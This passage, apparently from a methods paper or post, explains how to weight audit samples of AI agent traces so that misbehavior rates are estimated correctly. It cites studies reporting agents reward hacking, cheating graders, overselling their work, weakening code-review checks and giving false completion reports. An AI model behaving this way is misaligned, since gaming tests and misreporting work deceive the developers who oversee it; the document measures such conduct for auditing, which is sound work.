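where $\bar N$ is the average number of runs per task. The covariance across tasks is positive if tasks with more runs tend to have higher rates, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. The capped rate differs from the per-task rate by the same expression with $\min(N_t, k)$ in place of $N_t$. If tasks of every size have the same average rate, a cap causes no bias, however much individual tasks differ.

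A cap also causes no bias if every task has the same number of runs. The main *SWE-Marathon* experiment has 65 runs of each task, so any cap gives the same expected rate, even though gaming is very uneven across tasks. In the analysis of failures, gaming accounted for 25 of 61 on one task and none of 61 on another.

Biostatisticians call this problem *informative cluster size*. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as the patients of one hospital, and its size is informative when it is related to the outcome. In *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) give the example that people with fewer teeth tend to have teeth in worse condition. An average over all teeth then looks healthier than an average over people, because people with more teeth count for more in it. Seaman and colleagues distinguish the population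 of all members from the population of "typical" members, which gives each cluster equal weight. If tasks are the clusters and runs are the members, these two populations correspond to the per-run and per-task rates, respectively.

Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, estimated the effects in a real trial twice, once with equal weight for every patient and once with equal weight for every hospital. The trial compared two thresholds for giving blood transfusions to people with bleeding in the upper gut, at six hospitals with 91 to 201 patients each. The two estimates differed by more than 10% for 5 of 17 outcomes. On a scale of self-rated health, the difference between the two thresholds was 4.15 points when patients had equal weight and 2.84 when hospitals did. Some of this could be chance, because there were only six hospitals and the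 confidence intervals were wide. Kahan and colleagues say only that informative cluster size may be the reason.

The mixed-effects model, a common statistical method, gave a third estimate, 3.23. Its weights depend on the size of each cluster and how similar its members are, so the estimate can be biased for both averages. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) describes such weights as "driven implicitly by the data rather than by the scientific question". A cap that applies to only some tasks has much the same fault, except that its weights depend on how much the auditor can read.

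*Saturation in G* (2026) describes a family of averages in which a cluster's weight can be any function of its size $N$. A weight of $N$ gives the average over individuals, and a weight of 1 gives the average over clusters. An audit capped at $k$ traces per task uses a weight of $\min(N, k)$. This is a legitimate average, but it's hard to think of a question about agents that it answers.

Run counts and misbehavior can be correlated in a pool of agent traces for several reasons. People often rerun a task because the agent failed, and a task that is hard to do honestly may also produce more cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, offers some support for the link between difficulty and cheating. Its judges classed 82.5% of solutions as reward hacking in one family of tasks and 16.3% in another. The rate fell as the datasets grew, perhaps because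 a larger dataset makes an honest solution easier to find.

Popular projects can also be unusually troublesome. *SWE-chat* (2026) is the collection of real coding sessions that Lim and Neo sampled. Among its 20 topics, the debugging of version-control metadata tied for the highest rate of user pushback, at 74%. A repository belonging to the company whose software recorded the sessions supplied 61% of the prompts on that topic. The same company owns the repository that dominated Lim and Neo's pool. (Pushback is only a rough sign of misbehavior, since users can object to honest work.)

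Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for sessions in which the developer had to correct the agent or object to what it had done. After such a session, the next one in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of containing another such problem, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. This could mean that repositories have different underlying rates of these problems, or that one session's problems carry over into the next. A developer may also start a new session because the last one went badly, which would add sessions to the repositories with the most problems.

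Faulty graders are another cause. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), the Accio Team's account of training the office-work model Occamy-1.0, describes one way this happens. Developers often choose training tasks by how frequently an agent passes them. An impossible task should have a pass rate of zero, but an agent may pass it by reading the database behind a service instead of using the service as intended. The task then looks suitable for training, and the agent will attempt it many more times.

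A cap can also raise the reported rate. If maintainers withdraw a task as soon as they notice cheating, the tasks with the highest cheating rates will have the fewest runs. The cap would then remove traces from the larger tasks, where cheating is less common.

### Four cases from one task in the Occamy-1.0 audit

The Accio Team also audited 4,352 traces for reward hacking. Automatic detectors screened the traces, reviewers examined each one in the context of its task, and anything suspicious received a second review. The team confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. It confirmed four cases, all from repeated runs of the same task.

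If each trace is one run, the per-run rate is 4/4,352, or 0.09%. The effect of a cap depends on the number of tasks and the number of runs of the affected task, and the team published neither. The table shows how a cap of four traces per task would have changed three hypothetical pools, each with about 4,352 runs and 16 runs of every unaffected task.

| Runs of the affected task | Unaffected tasks | Traces read | Expected cases | Rate under the cap |
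|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 272 | about 1,090 | 4 | 0.37% |
| 16 | 271 | 1,088 | 1 | 0.09% |
| 352 | 250 | 1,004 | 0.05 | 0.005% |

The cap would have quadrupled the rate in the first pool and left it unchanged in the second. In the third, it would have divided the rate by about twenty, and the auditor would have had a more than 95% chance of finding no cases. Even in the second pool, where the cap causes no bias, the sample would have missed all four cases 27% of the time.

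A cap would also have weakened the evidence about the cause. The Accio Team inferred from the concentration in one task that the hacking came mainly from defects in tasks and graders rather than strategic deception by the model. An auditor who had read one run per task could have found at most one case and couldn't have known that it recurred. To avoid this, an auditor can read the remaining runs of any task where a case turns up. Those extra traces help explain the misbehavior, but they shouldn't count toward the percentage, because the auditor read them only after finding a case.

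### One work report per session

Caps can apply to units other than tasks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied the messages in which an agent tells a developer what it has done. In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed a database setup, but its new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

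To measure how often reports contain false or unsupported claims, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from *SWE-chat* and selected one report from each, except for 33 sessions where they could not select one. They excluded 16 reports as out of scope and 16 as unresolved, which left 435. Of these, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

Taking one report per session is a cap of one. All sessions had the same chance of selection, but the only report in a session was more likely to enter the sample than a report from a session with ten, and ten times as likely if the choice within a session was random. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reports had unequal inclusion probabilities and say their figure is not an estimate of prevalence for the whole collection. It is closer to a per-session rate, which is the chance that a report from a randomly chosen session is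 unfaithful.

The share of all reports that are unfaithful could be quite different from the per-session rate. In a hypothetical set of 100 sessions, 80 have one report each, and 30% of those reports are unfaithful. The other 20 have ten reports each, and 60% of those are unfaithful. The per-session rate is 36%, but 51% of the 280 reports are unfaithful.

Another finding from Yang and colleagues suggests that session length may well be informative. In a separate set of cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user turns. An unfaithful report can therefore lengthen a session and give the agent more opportunities to write reports. It is unclear whether this raises or lowers the per-report rate, because some of the later reports will be accurate corrections.

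### Whether to count tasks or runs

An auditor might accept the effect of a cap and deliberately report the per-task rate. The best argument for this is that the rate doesn't depend on how often somebody reran a task. In a benchmark, reruns may reflect crashed jobs or leftover budget, which have nothing to do with how the agent behaves.

This is especially useful for comparing agents. Suppose two agents both misbehave 30% of the time on one task and 1% of the time on each of 40 others. Agent A has 600 runs of the first task and agent B has 10, while both have 10 runs of every other task. Their per-run rates are 18.4% and 1.7%, although they behave identically. The per-task rate is 1.7% for both.

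But the number of tasks can be as arbitrary as the number of runs. If the benchmark's designers had divided the 600-run task into 60 slightly different versions with 10 runs each, the per-task rate would have been 18.4% instead of 1.7%, with the same agent doing the same work. This is a realistic concern because developers often generate tasks from templates. The Accio Team found that tasks with the same underlying structure can look varied but pose essentially the same problem. An auditor who reports a per-task rate should have a reason for treating each task as a separate unit, and may need to group near-copies first.

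Weighting tasks equally is also a poor choice when the run counts reflect real use. If customers made 600 requests of one kind and 10 of each of forty other kinds, 18.4% of their requests ended in misbehavior. A company needs that rate to estimate how many incidents to expect. Kahan and colleagues reason similarly about the transfusion trial. They consider the average over patients the relevant one because it gives the effect of a policy change on the whole patient population.

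The per-run rate is therefore usually better for logs of actual use. The per-task rate is better for a benchmark whose run counts are accidental, provided its tasks are reasonably distinct.

The share of tasks with at least one case can be much higher than either rate. In *SWE-Marathon*, 13.8% of runs contained an attempt to exploit the grader, but 15 of the 20 tasks (75%) had at least one such run. This share does increase with the number of runs per task. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of its runs on a task, the chance of seeing at least one case is 5% in 5 runs and 48% in 65.

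An auditor can estimate the per-task rate by calculating the percentage of misbehaving traces within each task and averaging those percentages. This works even when some tasks have fewer traces than the cap. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* describes an equivalent method for trials, which weights each observation by one divided by the size of its cluster. In a capped sample, that size is the number of traces read from the task. Estimating the per-run rate from the same sample also requires the total number of runs of each task, including unread runs.

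## Equal numbers from every domain

Balancing domains, also called *equal allocation*, means drawing the same number of traces from each domain regardless of its size. The alternative is *proportional allocation*, which gives each domain the same share of the sample as it has of the pool.

Suppose a pool contains 900 coding runs and 100 web runs, and the agent misbehaves in 2% of the coding runs and 20% of the web runs. That makes 18 + 20 = 38 cases, a per-run rate of 3.8%. An auditor has time to read 100 traces.

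| | Proportional allocation | Equal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Coding traces read | 90 | 50 |
| Web traces read | 10 | 50 |
| Expected coding cases | 1.8 | 1 |
| Expected web cases | 2 | 10 |
| Unweighted rate | 3.8% | 11% |

With proportional allocation, the raw percentage equals the per-run rate on average, so an auditor who wants only that rate doesn't need weights. But the sample then has only ten web traces, and there is about a one in ten chance that none of them shows any misbehavior, even though a fifth of web runs do. Equal allocation provides fifty web traces, which would almost certainly include several cases, enough to start describing what goes wrong on the web and to compare it with coding. However, the raw percentage then estimates the domain-averaged rate, which is almost three times the per-run rate.

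Both figures are averages of the same domain rates with different weights. If $r_d$ is the rate in domain $d$ and $\pi_d$ is the weight of that domain, with the weights adding up to 1, the combined rate is

$$R = \sum_d \pi_d\, r_d.$$

Setting $\pi_d$ to each domain's share of the pool gives the per-run rate, and setting every $\pi_d$ to $1/D$ gives the domain-averaged rate. (The error formula for quotas gives the gap between them, with domains as the strata.) In statistics, *standardization* means choosing the weights in advance and applying them to every group under comparison. For any weights, $R$ lies between the lowest and highest domain rates, so the mix of domains matters only if their rates differ.

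### How much domains differ

Rates of misbehavior can differ a lot between domains. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported how often an early version of OpenAI's o3 reward hacked, meaning it tried to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The model did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a suite of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of runs, on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks. If the two sets of runs were pooled, the overall rate would be about 1% with 99% of runs from HCAST, 3.6% with 90%, and 15% with an even split.

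METR suggested several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, the tasks may have been harder, and the software around the model was different. METR also used different methods to find suspicious runs in the two suites, which may explain some of the gap. The rate within RE-Bench also depended on the choice of tasks, since o3 hacked in every run of one task.

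Those figures are dated, but newer ones vary just as widely. CAISI found in late 2025 that cheating had produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of its logs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on its internal CVE-Bench. Both benchmarks test hacking skills, so an auditor who put them in a single "cyber" domain would have hidden a sixteenfold difference.

 

*SpecBench* (2026), a study of long coding jobs, found reward-hacking rates of roughly 70% to 84% on Kernel-Bench, depending on the model, and much lower rates on ALE-Bench.

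*BAITBENCH* shows how a benchmark's design can set its overall rate. Its three families of tasks have reward-hacking rates of 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3%, and the overall rate of 57.1% is their plain average. If half the runs had come from the family with the lowest rate and a quarter from each of the others, the overall rate would have been 46.9%, even if the agents behaved the same way within each family.

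Other recent figures cover only successful runs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* puts cheating at 16% or more of successful runs on tasks that take at least eight hours. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution. Neither figure is comparable with o3's 0.7%, which covers all runs, but they give auditors reason not to assume that cheating is rare in coding.

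### Coding sessions from two sources

Domains can also be sources of data. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organization Transluce, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public *SWE-chat* collection and the rest from Transluce staff's own work. A language model judged whether the agent had *oversold* its work, by making it sound more complete or better tested than it was, and whether it had *evaded monitoring*, by weakening a check on its work without permission. The model marked a case as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences.

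The last two columns below are new calculations from the published rates and session counts.

| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions | Pooled | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% | 1.1% | about 1% |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% | about 1% |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% | 8.8% | 7.7% |

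Pooling the two sources gives nearly the same average as weighting them equally, because they are similar in size. But neither average describes either source well. A team whose work resembled the public sessions would see severe overselling at a rate above the pooled 1.1%, and a team like Transluce's would see it far less often.

Transluce charts the two sources separately, but its conclusion gives 1.8% and 1.9% as the rates for all 8,600 transcripts. Those rates are for the public sessions alone.

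The gap between the sources may reflect differences in the opportunity to evade review as much as differences in the agents. Transluce points out that many sessions have no review process to evade. One user contributed 41 of the severe evasion cases in the public data, almost half the total, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit rules about code review. A source's rate can therefore depend heavily on which users it includes.

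### The weights behind PrefixGuard's sample

*PrefixGuard* sampled 125 failed runs from each benchmark, so each sampled trace stands for 1/125 of that benchmark's available runs. One label reviewers gave was *unresolved exit*, for runs in which the agent submitted its work, declared it complete, gave up or handed over the task with a specific problem still unresolved.

| Benchmark | Failed runs available | Share of all failed runs | Runs each trace stands for | Unresolved exits in 125 traces |
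|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 365 | 9% | 2.9 | 83 |
| TerminalBench | 2,318 | 59% | 18.5 | 20 |
| SkillsBench | 794 | 20% | 6.4 | 6 |
| WebArena | 469 | 12% | 3.8 | 51 |
| All | 3,946 | 100% | | 160 of 500 |

The unweighted rate of unresolved exits is 160/500, or 32.0%. Multiplying each benchmark's count by the number of runs each of its traces represents gives about 843 unresolved exits in 3,946 failed runs, or 21.4%. The unweighted rate is higher mainly because tau2-bench makes up a quarter of the sample but only 9% of the failed runs, and two-thirds of its sampled traces were labeled as unresolved exits.

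The correction is very different for other labels, so no single adjustment could correct the whole list. *Partial progress*, in which the agent fixes one problem but leaves another necessary condition unmet, falls from 22.6% to 13.2%. Repeated misuse of tools barely changes, from 4.6% to 4.5%, because its rate was fairly similar across the benchmarks.

The weighted figures still have a weakness that sampling didn't cause. Reviewers couldn't assess 147 of the 500 traces, including 87 of the 125 from SkillsBench. The calculations above count those traces as free of the behavior, so SkillsBench's low rates may partly reflect a lack of evidence.

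### Rankings that depend on the mix

The mix of domains can also change which of two agents looks better. The agent from the first example, here called agent A, has rates of 2% in coding and 20% on the web. Agent B has rates of 4% in coding and 10% on the web.

| | Coding | Web | 90% coding, 10% web | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 11% |
| Agent B | 4% | 10% | 4.6% | 7% |

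Agent A looks better in the coding-heavy mix and agent B looks better with equal weights. The two tie when coding makes up five-sixths of the mix. Someone who chose the mix after seeing the four domain rates could make either agent look better.

This reversal is possible only because each agent has the lower rate in one domain. If one agent had the lower rate in both, it would also have the lower overall rate under any mix the two agents shared. If their mixes differ, it can have the higher overall rate. Suppose agent C has rates of 1% in coding and 9% on the web, both lower than B's. If 80% of C's runs are on the web, its per-run rate is 7.4%, compared with 4.6% for B when 10% of B's runs are on the web. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and using the same domain weights for both agents removes it. Weighting the two domains equally gives C a rate of 5% and B a rate of 7%.

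In the public data from its study, Transluce found overselling of any severity in 62.2% of 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.4% of 46 sessions with Claude Opus 4.7. It warns against comparing the models because people use different models for different tasks, and each model's sessions were a different, non-random subset. Standardizing the mix of tasks could help if somebody sorted the sessions by type of task and every model had enough sessions of each type, but it couldn't correct for differences within a type. Transluce suggests replaying the same tasks with each model.

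A reversal of this kind occurred in a real benchmark, though for accuracy instead of misbehavior. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for working out why an agent run failed. One goal was to identify which role in a team of agents was responsible, such as the planner or the agent that carried out the plan. The benchmark has 1,140 failed runs from five sources, and 685 of them come from TravelPlanner.

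A method that read the whole trace at once identified the right role in 26.2% of the runs. Weighting the five sources equally raises the accuracy of the same predictions to 48.2%, because it reduces TravelPlanner's share from 60% to 20%. The method was right only 7.2% of the time on TravelPlanner, compared with 42% to 82% on the other sources.

Two other methods switched order. One read the trace step by step, and the other searched for the error by repeatedly halving the trace. The step-by-step method scored 22.2% against the other's 23.0% in the original mix, but 41.8% against 40.8% with equal weights. These differences are small, but they don't come from sampling different traces, because both comparisons use the same predictions on all 1,140 runs.

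### Equal weights as a declared standard

Zhang and colleagues also released LongRCA-Mini, a smaller set of 200 runs with 40 from each source. It includes almost all of the 42 runs from Terminal-Bench 2 but only about one in 17 from TravelPlanner. Its scores give the five sources equal weight, so Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing them with averages that use the original proportions. They give a formula for converting between the two. For the method that reads the whole trace, the conversion changes the accuracy on LongRCA-Mini from 48.5% to 26.6%, close to the 26.2% on the full benchmark.

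Equal weights don't require equal numbers of traces. When Zhang and colleagues considered a sample of 300, Terminal-Bench 2 could supply only 42 runs, while each of the other sources would supply 64 or 65. They kept the weights equal by calculating a score for each source and then averaging the scores. An auditor who pooled the 300 traces would get a score that reflects neither equal weights nor the original mix of sources.

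The case for equal weights is much the same as for the per-task rate, since the mix of a benchmark pool is often an accident. *PrefixGuard* took its TerminalBench data from a public collection of 34,397 traces covering 89 tasks, while its WebArena data had 6,047 traces covering 812 tasks. TerminalBench dominates the combined pool because more of its traces were available, which doesn't reflect how people use agents. A per-run rate for that pool would be accurate but useful to few people. Equal weights are simple to state, and they stay the same when somebody adds another thousand runs to one benchmark.

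But the result is a standardized index, not a prevalence. A reader might take Agent A's equal-weight rate of 11% to mean 110 cases in its 1,000 runs, when there are 38. As with tasks, equal weights are a poor choice for a log of actual use.

The list of domains can also be as arbitrary as the list of tasks. For example, CAISI's lower bounds average 1.8% if the three benchmarks get equal weight, but 1.4% if the two hacking benchmarks form one domain with the same weight as coding, and neither grouping is obviously wrong. Both averages assume that the two kinds of cheating CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified, at 0.1% and 0.2%, occurred in different logs.

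Equal weights are a fair standard for comparing agents if the auditor declares the domains and weights before seeing the results and doesn't call the average a prevalence. Weights based on each domain's expected use are better when the auditor has a reasonable estimate of that use. Statisticians similarly calculate a price index as an average with declared weights based on what households buy.

Auditors can avoid much of this dispute by publishing the rate in each domain. Readers can then combine the rates using their own weights. From the four domain rates, a company whose work is 90% coding would get 3.8% for agent A and 4.6% for agent B, while a leaderboard maintainer would get 11% and 7%. The 21.4% figure for unresolved exits could be calculated only because *PrefixGuard* published its counts for each benchmark.

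Readers also need each domain's share of the failed runs to use as weights, because *PrefixGuard* reports rates per failure. tau2-bench has 17% of all runs in the full data but 9% of the failures, because its agents succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Weighting by shares of all runs would incorrectly give 25.2% for unresolved exits instead of 21.4%.

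## Weights that recover the pool's rate

An auditor who knows each sampled run's inclusion probability, or its chance of being selected, can correct for outcome quotas, task caps and domain balancing in one calculation. The *design weight* of a sampled run is one divided by that probability. A run with a 1 in 72 chance of selection has a weight of 72, because it represents itself and 71 unsampled runs. Adding up the weights of the sampled runs that misbehaved gives an estimate of how many runs in the whole pool misbehaved.

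Suppose an auditor divides a pool of 10,000 runs into four cells by domain and recorded outcome, then reads 100 traces from each cell. This design combines an outcome quota with domain balancing.

| Cell | Runs in the pool | True rate | Cases in the pool | Expected cases in 100 traces | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding successes | 7,200 | 1% | 72 | 1 | 72 | 72 |
| Coding failures | 1,800 | 10% | 180 | 10 | 18 | 180 |
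| Web successes | 400 | 2% | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Web failures | 600 | 30% | 180 | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | 4.4% | 440 | 43 | | 440 |

The raw rate is 43/400, or 10.75%. The weighted rate is 440/10,000, or 4.4%, which is correct. Correcting for only one of the two rules leaves part of the error. Restoring only the pool's mix of successes and failures gives 5.9%, and restoring only its mix of domains gives 6.6%.

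The same weights work for other rates, such as the rate of misbehavior among failed runs. In the sample, 20% of failed traces show the misbehavior, but the weighted count is 360 cases in 2,400 failed runs, or 15%.

### Why the weighted rate is right on average

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, set out the general method for samples with unequal chances of selection. Let $y_i$ be 1 if run $i$ shows the misbehavior and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\pi_i$ now stand for the run's inclusion probability. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the per-run rate from a sample $s$ is

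$$\hat r_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

To see why this works, let $I_i$ be 1 if run $i$ enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then a sum over the whole pool in which $I_i$ is the only random quantity. On average $I_i$ equals $\pi_i$, so

$$E[\hat r_{HT}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E[I_i]\,y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = \frac{M}{N}.$$

The proof requires every $\pi_i$ to be known and greater than zero. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026), a recent review, calls the second condition positivity. Sampling only from a band of task success rates, as described earlier, violates it. The proof doesn't assume anything about why agents misbehave, and it doesn't require the auditor to pick runs independently of one another.

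Similar algebra explains the error in the raw percentage. With a fixed sample size, the raw rate averages the true rate multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{average inclusion probability of misbehaving runs}}{\text{average inclusion probability of all runs}}.$$

In the four-cell example, the auditor reads 4% of all runs but, on average, 9.8% of the misbehaving ones. The raw rate is therefore about 2.44 times the pool's rate.

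### The Hájek estimator

An estimate can be right on average but useless in every individual case. Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, describes a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but will weigh only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on choosing at random, so they give Sambo a 99/100 chance of being picked and each of the other 49 elephants a 1/4,900 chance.

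They pick Sambo. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is then 100/99 of Sambo's weight, barely more than one elephant. If they had picked Jumbo, the largest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The average over all possible draws is exactly right, but every draw gives an absurd answer.

The problem is that the weights don't add up to 50 elephants. They add up to 1.01 if Sambo is picked and 4,900 if Jumbo is. The Hájek estimator fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights in the sample:

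$$\hat r_{H} = \frac{\sum_{i \in s} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in s} 1/\pi_i}.$$

Multiplying the corresponding average by 50 gives 50 times Sambo's weight, the estimate the owner originally wanted to use. This is called a ratio estimate because chance affects both its numerator and its denominator. Hájek studied such estimates in *On the theory of ratio estimates* (1958), long before Basu's example. According to *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026), Hájek proposed a more general version of this formula in his response to Basu.

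In the four-cell example, the weights always add up to 10,000, so both estimators give the same answer. The estimators differ when the size or makeup of the sample is left to chance. Suppose each of 1,000 runs has an independent 10% chance of selection, and 90% of the runs misbehave. If the auditor draws 120 traces and 108 of them show misbehavior, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 108%. The Hájek estimate is 90%, and it can never exceed 100%.

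Datta and Polson, following a standard textbook, say the Hájek estimator is the only option if the size of the pool is unknown. Otherwise, it is usually better than the Horvitz-Thompson estimator if the sample size varies, if most values lie close to the average, or if units with high values tend to have low inclusion probabilities. In their simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator's mean squared error was 1.6 times Hájek's when the chance of a "yes" ranged from 10% to 40%, and 4.3 times Hájek's when it ranged from 60% to 90%.

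Hájek's estimator has a small bias. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) notes that when units enter the sample independently, this bias shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the expected sample size. It also suggests that most researchers who calculate a weighted average already use this estimator, perhaps without knowing its name.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator can be better than the Hájek estimator when the values rise with the inclusion probabilities, which is one of the cases that *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2021) tests. For example, if an auditor is certain to read every misbehaving run and picks the others by independent coin flips, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is always exactly right, while the Hájek estimate varies with the number of other runs picked. Few auditors are in that position, so the Hájek estimator is the safer default.

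### Inclusion probabilities under all three rules

Suppose an auditor caps the number of traces per task, sets quotas for successes and failures, and takes equal numbers from each domain. The auditor can treat the quotas and the balancing as one rule by making each combination of domain and outcome a stratum and taking $n_h$ traces from stratum $h$. The cap adds a second factor to each trace's weight.

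Let $N_{th}$ be the number of runs of task $t$ in stratum $h$. The auditor first applies a cap of $k$ within the stratum, choosing at random which runs of each larger task to keep. This leaves $L_h = \sum_t \min(N_{th}, k)$ runs, and the auditor draws $n_h$ of them at random. A run enters the sample only if it survives the cap and is then drawn, so its inclusion probability is

$$\pi_i = \frac{\min(N_{th}, k)}{N_{th}} \times \frac{n_h}{L_h}.$$

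The formula requires a separate cap for each stratum. Suppose a task has 60 successes and 20 failures, and the cap is 8. If the auditor keeps 8 of the failures, each failure has an 8/20 chance of being kept. If the auditor instead keeps 8 of the task's 80 runs regardless of outcome, that chance is only 8/80. The number of failures left after the cap also varies each time the sample is drawn, so the second factor is no longer fixed.

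The order of the steps matters too. Suppose the 600 web failures from the earlier example consist of one task with 200 runs and 80 tasks with 5 runs each. The agent misbehaves in 60% of the large task's runs and 15% of the other runs. That makes 120 + 60 = 180 cases of misbehavior, or 30% as before. The auditor wants 100 traces with no more than five per task.

| | Cap, then draw 100 | Draw 100, then cap |
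|---|---|---|
| Expected traces from the large task | 1.2 | 5 |
| Expected traces from the other tasks | 98.8 | 66.7 |
| Weight of a trace from the large task | 162 | 40 |
| Weight of any other trace | 4.05 | 6 |
| Unweighted rate | 15.6% | 18.1% |
| Weighted rate | 30% | 30% |

If the auditor applies the cap first, 405 runs remain, and only five of them are from the large task. If the auditor draws the sample first, it will contain about 33 runs of the large task. The cap will then cut these to five, leaving about 72 traces instead of 100.

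Both procedures give the right answer with their own weights. But an auditor who draws first and then uses the weights for capping first gets a Hájek estimate of about 49%. The opposite mistake gives about 18%. The note "100 traces, at most five per task" alone therefore doesn't contain enough information to calculate the rate.

The weights can also give the per-task rate. The auditor divides the weight of each misbehaving trace by the total number of runs of its task, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the number of tasks in the pool.

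### Simulating the selection

Some selection procedures are too complicated for a formula to give each run's chance of selection. The *Harness-Bench* quota is one example, because each reassigned place or guaranteed minimum changes the chances of many runs at once.

*On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort, 2025) defines a unit's inclusion probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the possible selections that include it. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher puts ten rebel groups in random order and surveys the first three. Each group is in the first three in 30% of the possible orderings, so its inclusion probability is 30%.

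With thousands of runs, there are too many possible selections to list, so the auditor estimates each run's inclusion probability by simulation. The auditor repeats the whole selection procedure on the original list of runs, say 10,000 times with a new random seed each time, and counts how often each run is selected. A run that appears in 500 of the 10,000 selections has an estimated inclusion probability of 5% and a weight of 20. This takes little work, because the program uses only each run's task, domain and outcome, and nobody has to read any more traces.

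Small probabilities take more repetitions to estimate. A run whose true weight is 162 would appear about 62 times in 10,000 selections, and chance could easily move that count by 13%. The auditor can improve the estimate by averaging over all the runs that the procedure treats alike. For the 200 runs of the large task in the last example, this reduces the typical error to less than 1%.

The simulation has to include every step that affected the sample, including any replacement of unreadable traces. It won't work if somebody picked traces by hand, because the computer can't repeat that person's decisions. It also gives no useful probabilities for a fixed rule such as "take the first five runs by date", because the rule selects the same runs every time.

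### When only pool totals are known

Auditors sometimes inherit a sample without any record of how it was chosen, although they can still count the runs in the pool. *Poststratification* means sorting the sampled traces into cells afterward and weighting each cell by its share of the pool. Lee (2026), in *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference*, gives the estimate as

$$\hat r_{PS} = \frac{\sum_h N_h\,\hat r_h}{N},$$

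where $N_h$ is the number of pool runs in cell $h$ and $\hat r_h$ is the rate among the traces sampled from it. The 16.7% rate of verification errors calculated earlier for *Harness-Bench* is an estimate of this kind, with two cells.

In the four-cell example, poststratification gives the same weights as before, since 7,200/100 is 72. It can also improve a simple random sample by correcting for an unlucky mix of cells. But it treats the sampled traces in each cell as representative of that cell. If whoever picked them preferred long or odd-looking traces, each cell's rate may be wrong, and knowing the pool's totals won't correct it.

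Poststratification needs a pool count for every cell and at least one sampled trace in each. An auditor may know only that the pool has 7,600 successes and 2,400 failures and, separately, 9,000 coding runs and 1,000 web runs. *Raking* needs only these separate totals. The auditor scales the weights of successes and failures to match the outcome totals, then scales the weights of coding and web traces to match the domain totals. The second step usually makes the outcome totals wrong again, so the auditor repeats both steps until all the totals match. Lee points out that raking also avoids the problem of empty cells.

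But raking relies on the sample for how domain and outcome are combined in the pool, and a quota sample represents this poorly. The table compares the quota sample of 100 traces per cell with a simple random sample of 400 that happened to contain 270, 80, 20 and 30 traces from the four cells. Both samples are assumed to have the pool's true rate within each cell.

| | True share of the pool | Share after raking the quota sample | Share after raking the random sample |
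|---|---|---|---|
| Coding successes | 72% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| Coding failures | 18% | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| Web successes | 4% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Web failures | 6% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Estimated rate | 4.4% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

In the pool, 20% of coding runs and 60% of web runs failed. The quota sample has 50% failures in both domains, and raking lowers both to 24%. This makes web failures, which have by far the most misbehavior, less than half as common as they are in the pool. The random sample roughly preserves the difference between the domains, so raking works well there and gives a better estimate than the sample's raw rate of 5.0%.

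Raking the quota sample would have given exactly 4.4% if failure had raised the misbehavior rate by the same number of percentage points in both domains, but it raises the rate by 9 points in coding and 28 on the web. An auditor who has design weights can avoid this problem by starting the raking from those instead of from equal weights.

### Weighting in *Agent Skills in the Wild*

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) applied weights in a study of security flaws in agent skills, which are add-ons that contain instructions for an agent and sometimes scripts for it to run. Its units are skills instead of runs, but the sampling problem is the same.

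Liu and colleagues collected skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. An automated scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills that remained after filtering. They also drew a sample of 1,218 skills to compare categories, and 38.7% of those were vulnerable.

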